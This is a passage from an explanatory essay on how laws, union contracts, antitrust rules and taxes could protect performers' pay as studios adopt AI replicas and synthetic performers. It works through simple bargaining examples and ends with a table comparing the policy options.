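The film and television contract runs until June 30, 2030, so actors have in effect given up striking over its AI terms until then. Synthetic performers could improve a great deal in four years. The synthetic performer Tilly Norwood had not yet appeared when actors approved the 2023 contract.

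SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that contracts usually last three years. The studios asked for a fourth to make the industry more stable, and the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. The union also won a merged pension plan and higher payments when films move to streaming. Members ratified the deal with 91 percent of the vote, though only about 19 percent of those eligible voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

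In the meantime, the union can still bargain over each proposed use of a Synthetic. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that this allows talks "in real time on real projects" and helps prepare for more concrete rules in the next contract. SAG-AFTRA can seek better terms from advertisers sooner, since their contract expires on March 31, 2028.

A strike in 2026 might have achieved little, since members would have given up wages to stop something that hardly any studio was doing. But because it waited, the union may have to fight for a levy after the studios have built synthetic performers and have a reason to avoid paying it.

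### Producers outside the contract

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it or authorise someone to sign for them. SAG-AFTRA's *Television Animation Agreements 2023* (2023) acknowledges that much of the voiceover industry is non-union, with "zero A.I. protections". Software can already do this work fairly well.

Phone serials are among the few productions in which AI already replaces leading actors, but their union coverage is weak even when a big studio makes them. If an AMPTP company starts to produce them on more than an experimental scale, the union can ask for talks about terms. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors who negotiate on their own. Until then, pay is negotiable and many of the usual contract terms don't apply.

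Outside producers can also weaken the position of a star who never works for them. Suppose two studios each own a synthetic performer worth 80, but only one has to pay a levy of 20 to use it. The bidding then goes as it did when only one studio owned a synthetic performer, and the star gets 30, compared with 40 if both owed the levy. The studio that owes the levy hires her and keeps 70, while its rival makes 80 with its synthetic performer. The studio that owes the levy therefore has a reason to resist it at the next negotiation, or to buy finished films from companies that don't owe it.

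Crabtree-Ireland calls collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI so far. But he has also asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over copies of their voice and likeness, even against producers that hadn't signed a union contract. Those rights would not cover a synthetic performer that resembles no real person.

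## Which laws could protect workers' share?

A law can bind producers that never sign a union contract, and it doesn't expire every few years. Khoriaty argues for legislation in *Artificial Actors* partly because, without it, the actors' union must keep renegotiating its AI protections and risk strikes that most actors can't afford.

In the running example, a law can raise the star's pay by reducing what the studio would earn without her, or by improving her alternatives, for instance by keeping a second studio in the bidding. A law can also give performers part of the studio's profit without changing the star's pay. Most of the laws passed so far reduce what a studio would earn without the star, and they cover only digital replicas.

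### Rights over a face and a voice

California and New York both have laws against vague replica contracts. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, usually known by its bill number, AB 2602, makes a clause unenforceable if three things are true:

- The clause lets an employer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
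- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract covers replicas.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's law applies to new replica performances since January 1, 2025, even under older contracts. New York's law covers only contracts signed or changed since that date. Both laws mainly help people who would have signed whatever they were offered. A newcomer is still bound by a broad clause if their lawyer negotiated it and its terms are clearly stated.

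Another California law, AB 1836, widens the ban on unauthorised replicas of dead celebrities, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. New York expanded its protection for the dead in December 2025. These laws mainly benefit heirs, but living actors gain a little too, because studios can't cast a dead star for free.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also covers software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. This helps artists who can't afford a lawsuit, but it also gives the company a say in enforcing the right.

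*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) describes two new rights. One would protect everyone, famous or not, from having realistic imitations of their appearance or voice published without their consent. The other would protect performers from unauthorised digital reproductions of their performances. Parody and satire would mostly be exempt. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), protection under the draft would last until 50 years after death, and people could use European Union rules to have platforms remove the imitations.

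The Danish plan has been delayed repeatedly. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) gave a start date of March 31, 2026, which was later moved to July 1. The government put forward a new bill in October, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)). In *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026), the lawyer Peter Gustav Olson suggests that other countries may follow.

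The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a national right to authorise digital replicas in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). A single senator can block only a fast-track vote, so the bill could still pass through the ordinary process, which takes much more of the Senate's time.

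### What these rights don't reach

The NO FAKES Act covers a replica only if it is "readily identifiable" as a particular human being. California's law uses the same words, and the Danish draft protects "natural persons". A synthetic performer that resembles no real person falls outside all three. The NO FAKES Act also protects companies that supply general-purpose AI tools, unless they design or promote a product mainly for copying specific people without permission. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms back the bill. These backers might be less willing to support a bill that restricted synthetic performers.

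The value of a likeness right therefore depends on how good synthetic performers are. Suppose only one studio wants the star, and it could make 80 with an unauthorised replica of her. It would pay her 15. If the law bans the replica and the studio's next best choice is the human replacement, worth 60, her pay rises to 25. But if the studio also owns a synthetic performer worth 75, her pay rises only to 17.5:

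10 + ½ × (100 − 75 − 10) = 17.5

Once the synthetic performer is as good as the replica, the right adds nothing to what this studio pays her.

A 2024 dispute shows how hard it can be to distinguish a replica of someone's voice from another synthetic voice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. OpenAI later released a voice called Sky that her friends and family thought was hers. The company said that another actress had recorded it. Johansson's lawyers wrote two letters, and OpenAI withdrew the voice, according to her statement in the California State Assembly's *Usage of Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in the Entertainment Industry* (2024). No court ruled on whether Sky infringed her rights. Johansson was famous and had good lawyers, and Altman had drawn attention to the resemblance by posting the word "her", the title of a film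 in which she voices an AI system. An unknown narrator would have had trouble persuading anyone that a similar voice was hers.

The best objection to likeness rights is that they encourage producers to use invented faces instead of replicas of real performers. If a replica requires a contract, a fee and perhaps a lawyer, some producers will choose an invented face that requires none of these. This matters most for unknown performers, whose replicas bring no extra audience. Likeness rights should still help stars license their replicas, which are worth paying for.

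### Could a company end up owning a performer's face?

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has warned for more than a decade that strong publicity rights can hurt the people they are meant to protect. If the right is property that can be sold, a studio, record label or manager could buy it, and the performer might then need the new owner's permission to use her own face and voice commercially. Tennessee's statute, for example, makes the right "freely assignable". Creditors might also try to take the right. After winning a civil judgment against O.J. Simpson, the father of one of the murder victims asked a California court to transfer Simpson's publicity rights to him. The court refused in 2006, but such claims are easier to make when the law treats identity as ordinary property.

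Supporters of transferable rights reply that a right nobody can buy is worth less to the person who has it. An unknown actor may prefer $50,000 now to a small chance of charging millions later. An advertiser will also pay more for a replica if its competitors can't use it.

The NO FAKES Act does not let living people sell the right to control their digital replicas, and a June 2026 amendment also ruled out transfers through bankruptcy, liens and court orders. But it allows an exclusive licence covering every use of a person's replica for up to ten years. During those years the licence holder would have most of the control that worries Rothman.

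Suppose an unknown actor gives a studio an exclusive ten-year replica licence for a fee of 1 per film. After three years she is a star, and a film with her replica would earn 80 before the fee. The studio's fallback is now 79. If no other studio is bidding for her, its offer for a performance in person is:

10 + ½ × (100 − 79 − 10) = 15.5

Without the licence she would get 25. If she makes one film a year, the licence costs her 9.5 a year for its seven remaining years, or 66.5 in all. By granting the licence, she gave the studio something very like its own synthetic performer before she knew what it was worth.

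### Would a seven-year limit work?

If the licence lasted only seven years, she would lose 9.5 a year for four years instead of seven, a total of 38. California's seven-year rule, which freed Olivia de Havilland in 1944, might not apply to the licence. The rule limits contracts for personal services, and a studio could argue that an actor performs no service while the studio uses her replica. She could answer that AB 2602 places replica clauses in the Labor Code and defines them by the work she would otherwise have done in person. The legislature could settle this by adding replica licences to the seven-year rule.

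The NO FAKES Act's ten-year limit on licences has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to licences governed by a union contract that addresses replicas, so many film actors would have to rely on whatever SAG-AFTRA had negotiated. And films made under a licence can stay in use after it ends, on the licence's terms. This is reasonable for a film already in cinemas, but because a replica can work much faster than a person, a studio could use the last months of a licence to make years' worth of new films and release them slowly. A better rule would limit the number of films or set a deadline for their release.

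Exclusivity clauses also need a limit. AB 2602 explicitly does not restrict them, so a studio may be able to combine a replica licence with the performer's promise not to work for anyone else. A star can't invite bids from rival studios if her contract bars her from both working for them in person and licensing her replica to them.

Short replica licences give a studio less reason to offer an actor her first part, since it expects to lose the replica just as she becomes famous. The studio can still sign her to appear in several films in person, as Marvel does with little-known actors. Capping the length of replica licences therefore leaves the studio some return on discovering her, while preserving her power to refuse later work.

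### Paying for the performances that train AI

A rule about training could cover synthetic performers that likeness rights don't, because making them requires recordings of real performers. As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2602* also covered clauses that let an employer use someone's voice and likeness to train generative AI, but the enacted law does not mention training.

Copyright gives actors little help. A studio normally owns the copyright in its films, so it can train software on them without infringing copyright. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress who claimed a separate copyright in her five-second appearance in a film. The judges feared that a film with a large cast would otherwise have thousands of copyrights, any of which could hold up its release.

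Khoriaty would change the definitions in the Copyright Act to give performers some protection. The main objection, which appears in the Garcia ruling, is that a minor actor could demand a large payment just before a premiere. This is a serious problem, but a narrower right that covered only AI training would avoid most of it, because a studio could still release and sell its film if an actor refused to license her performance for training.

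When an outside company does the training, American courts ask whether it is fair use, an exception to copyright. Two federal judges in California considered this in June 2025, in cases about books. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm. But he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works. A studio suing an AI company over films might use that argument, but most of the actors in those films would have no claim of their own.

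Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would help artists go to court when companies use their copyrighted works to train AI (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*, 2026). It should help songwriters more than film actors, because songwriters more often own copyrights.

How performers are paid matters as much as whether they have a right to payment. Suppose a studio pays performers 5 once, to train a synthetic performer worth 80. When it later negotiates with a star, the 5 is already spent, so its fallback is still 80 and her pay is still 15. If it instead has to pay 5 for each film in which it uses the synthetic performer, its fallback falls to 75 and her pay rises to 17.5. A one-off payment can still protect her if it is large enough to stop the studio from building the synthetic performer, but 5 would not stop a studio that expects to save 10 on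 each of ten films.

Individual consent also gives most performers very little bargaining power. Suppose a company would gain $20 million from a synthetic voice and needs recordings from any 90 of 100 narrators. If one narrator refuses, the company can use the others, so her consent is worth nothing to it. If all 100 refuse together, they can block the product, and an equal split of the gain with the company would bring them $10 million, or $100,000 each. A training right would therefore help narrators most if they could use it collectively, but doing so may be illegal if they are independent contractors.

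### Letting contractors bargain together

American antitrust law exempts employees' unions, but independent contractors who agree on a price can face a price-fixing case. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. But in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the labour exemption could cover jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race, even if they were contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their work. That same year, the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively.

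Film actors under SAG-AFTRA contracts already have this protection. A clearer exemption would help models, virtual streamers and the many non-union narrators. Critics object that groups of contractors could act as cartels and overcharge customers. Europe partly addresses this by limiting its exemption to people who work alone, which keeps out larger businesses. A group of narrators also has less power to overcharge when customers can use software instead.

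### Keeping employers in competition

Studios that agree not to hire each other's staff, as they did in 1931, now risk heavy damages. In 2010 the Justice Department settled with Pixar, Lucasfilm and several technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees. Animation workers then sued, and Disney, DreamWorks, Sony and Blue Sky settled for a total of nearly $170 million. Cases like this can restore the second bidder in the running example. But they require an agreement between studios, and a studio that owns a good synthetic performer can lose interest in a star without one.

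Antitrust law also allows some cooperation between employers. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that football clubs bargaining jointly with a players' union were exempt from antitrust claims over the pay terms they imposed after talks failed. Actors would therefore probably lose an antitrust case against the studios for jointly refusing to pay a levy on synthetic performers.

Through merger review, regulators can stop companies that bid for the same workers from combining. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators should consider competition for workers separately from prices for consumers, and the hospital evidence suggests that large mergers of local rivals lower the pay of specialised workers. Review is harder when a merger hurts only a few kinds of performer, as David Koepp's account of Disney and Fox illustrates. Regulators could ask studios for records of competing offers, which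 would show how often the two merging companies were the top bidders for the same person.

Merger review would protect stars more if it came before synthetic performers improved. Once synthetic performers have reduced how much more a star earns than she could in her next-best job, she loses less from a merger.

### Is there a new use for the 1948 remedy?

The Paramount decrees separated studios from cinemas. The closest equivalent today would separate streaming services from the studios that make their programmes. This could help writers and producers, because a service with no studio of its own has to buy from outsiders. Stars would gain if more of those outsiders could afford to bid for them. The old objection, that two separate companies may each add a profit margin, still applies.

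The remedy works less well for synthetic performers. If a law barred studios from owning them, studios would have to rent them from independent AI companies. In the earlier example with two studios, the star's pay would rise from 20 to 30 if a single outside supplier charged each studio 10. But if several suppliers offered equally good performers and competed on price, the rental fee would drop towards zero and her pay would fall back to about 20.

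Separation therefore helps the star only if the AI supplier has enough market power to charge a high price, and antitrust law usually tries to prevent that. A levy would more directly raise the price of using a synthetic performer, and the money could go to human performers instead of the supplier.

Keeping a dominant AI supplier from buying a studio may still be justified. The supplier could give its own studio better software and charge rivals more, or refuse to supply them. If those rivals then made fewer films, stars would have fewer bidders. This is a better argument for requiring equal access to the software than for splitting up every studio that develops its own.

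### Labels on synthetic performers

New York has the only law described here that deals directly with synthetic performers. Since June 9, 2026, it has required advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" when one appears in an advertisement. The definition of a synthetic performer in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) is close to SAG-AFTRA's. The duty applies even if the advertisement misleads nobody, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). It also applies to out-of-state advertisers whose advertisements reach New York audiences, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) points out.

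A label lowers the advertiser's fallback if it makes the advertisement less effective. In the earlier film example, a 6.2 percent drop in revenue raised the star's pay from 15 to nearly 20, but that percentage came from ratings of stories and poems. Nobody knows whether people who see the label on a clothing advertisement buy less.

The law's penalties are also small: $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a synthetic model saves an advertiser $20,000 and the label would cost it $10,000 in sales, paying the fine is cheaper than labeling the ad or hiring a human model. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives individuals no express right to sue, so enforcement probably depends on state officials.

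New York's law covers only advertisements, not films themselves. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* lists an exemption for advertisements for films, television and games that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. Audio-only advertisements are also exempt, so the law does not cover radio voice work. Extending the law to films would face a stronger free-speech objection, because American courts generally protect films more than advertisements. It would also do little for extras, since few people would avoid a film because its stadium crowd was generated by software.

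Labeling synthetic performers costs little and leaves the choice to audiences, but it protects human performers only if audiences care whether a performer is human.

### Would a tax on automation help?

A tax could protect workers whether or not audiences cared. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues, unusually, that the tax would benefit the firms that pay it. In its model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings but loses only part of the spending they cut, because the rest would have gone to its rivals.

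In the paper's illustrative example, converted to dollars, seven firms each pay workers $100 a task. AI does a task for $30, saving $70, but handing the task over adds a cost that rises from zero for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Replaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, so they lose $70 per automated task. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by $35.

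The firm that automates bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5. It keeps automating until the extra cost of automating another task reaches $70 − $5 = $65, at 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms counted the whole loss, they would stop at $70 − $35 = $35, or 35 percent, and all of them would earn more. Promising each other to stop there wouldn't work, because each firm earns more by automating further, whatever the others do. A tax of $30 a task, equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others, would bring automation down to 35 percent.

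More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. Taxing a fixed share of profits doesn't help, because the level of automation that maximises a firm's profit before the tax still maximises it afterwards. A basic income makes losing a job less painful, but it doesn't change the firm's choice either, because it is paid to everyone regardless of automation.

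This is a poor argument for a tax on synthetic performers alone, because actors buy a tiny share of cinema tickets. If replaced actors would have spent 1 percent of their income on films instead of 50 percent, the same calculation gives a tax of 60 cents, not $30. The argument applies to automation across an economy, where the people losing pay are a large share of the customers. A film tax needs a different justification, such as fairness to performers or the waste that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe when firms automate mainly to avoid paying rents.

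The result also depends on what happens to the people AI replaces. If they recovered all their lost pay, the right tax would be zero. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses, but nobody yet knows how far AI will follow that pattern.

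### The cost of slowing useful technology

Jackson and Kanik reach nearly the opposite conclusion about taxes. In their model, everyone AI replaces finds other work, though at lower pay, and total output grows. Taxing AI would reduce that growth. They would instead tax the workers whose wages rise because they are needed to build AI, and give the money to those whose wages fall, which could leave everyone better off than before AI.

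The tax rate needed depends on the tax's goal. If the goal is to keep replaced workers' spending at its old level, the rate has to rise at first but can fall later, because a richer economy can raise the same amount at a lower rate. If the goal is to give all workers an equal share of the gains, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves.

If AI had only one supplier, there would be less income to share. A tax on the supplier's profits would at first raise too little to compensate replaced workers, but it would eventually raise enough.

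The two models differ mostly in their assumptions. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, which makes taxing wages look harmless. They also leave out lost sales, which are central to *The AI Layoff Trap*. That paper's main version takes wages as fixed and includes no benefit from automation except lower costs, though its extensions relax both assumptions. Jackson and Kanik's approach looks better if most replaced workers quickly find decent jobs, but the case for slowing automation is stronger if many don't.

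A tax also needs a definition of what counts as automation. Software that fills a stadium with spectators might replace extras or effects artists. A tax on every use would cover uses like the torrent in *Young Washington*, which kept actors out of a dangerous stunt. A narrower tax would be easier for producers to avoid by describing the work differently.

### Giving performers a share of the profits

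A stake in the profits from AI would still give performers income after they lost the work. Laws that only affect their pay would not. Suppose performers jointly own a tenth of the studio's profit on every film. With a synthetic performer worth 80 and one studio, the star still gets 15, because the stake takes a tenth of the profit whether or not the studio hires her and so doesn't change her bargaining position. The performers' fund also receives 8.5. If the synthetic performer improves to 95 and replaces the star, the fund gets 9.5.

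Shared ownership would do little to slow automation. In the seven-firm example, giving workers half of all profits would reduce the automated share of tasks only from 65 to about 64 percent, and giving them all the profits would reduce it to 61 percent. Firms are also unlikely to offer it. In the same model, a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets back only about 7 cents in sales. Fox refused to give Harry Shearer a small share of the profits from *The Simpsons*, even in return for a huge pay cut, which suggests that real companies are very reluctant to share profits.

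A law could require film studios to pay a share of profit into a fund for workers, but it would have to define profit carefully. Hollywood's accounting has left many people who were promised a share of profit with nothing. Revenue is harder to manipulate, though a share of it would also take money from films that make a loss. Somebody would have to decide how to divide the fund between stars, extras and people who might have become actors if there had been more parts.

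| Option | Quantity changed | Who gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness rights | Studio's fallback, by ruling out unauthorised replicas | Recognisable performers and their heirs | Synthetic performers that resemble nobody are exempt |
| Limits on replica licences | How long a studio can use a replica at an old price | Newcomers who become stars | Studios can stockpile films and may try fewer unknowns |
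| One-off payment for training | Cost of building a synthetic performer | Performers whose recordings are used | No effect on a star's pay once the studio has built it |
| Royalty each time a studio uses a synthetic performer | Studio's fallback | Those performers, and stars | Performers need to bargain together to get much |
| Bargaining rights for contractors | What a group can withhold | Narrators, models and streamers | Groups may overcharge |
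| Action on no-poaching agreements | Number of bidders | Performers and staff whom rivals want | Requires an agreement between employers |
| Merger review that counts harm to workers | Number of bidders | Performers whom both merging companies want | Helps less as synthetic performers improve |
| Separating platforms from studios | Number of buyers for programmes | Independent producers, writers and some stars | May raise costs |
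| Separating AI suppliers from studios | Price of using a synthetic performer | Stars, if the supplier can charge a high price | No help if suppliers compete |
| Disclosure rules | Revenue from synthetic performances | Performers whose audiences care that they are human | New York's fines are low, and films are exempt |
| Automation tax | Cost of each automated task | Workers whom firms would otherwise replace | Can block useful technology and is hard to define |
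| Shared ownership | Who receives the profit | Performers as a group, including those replaced | Saves few jobs and depends on honest accounting |
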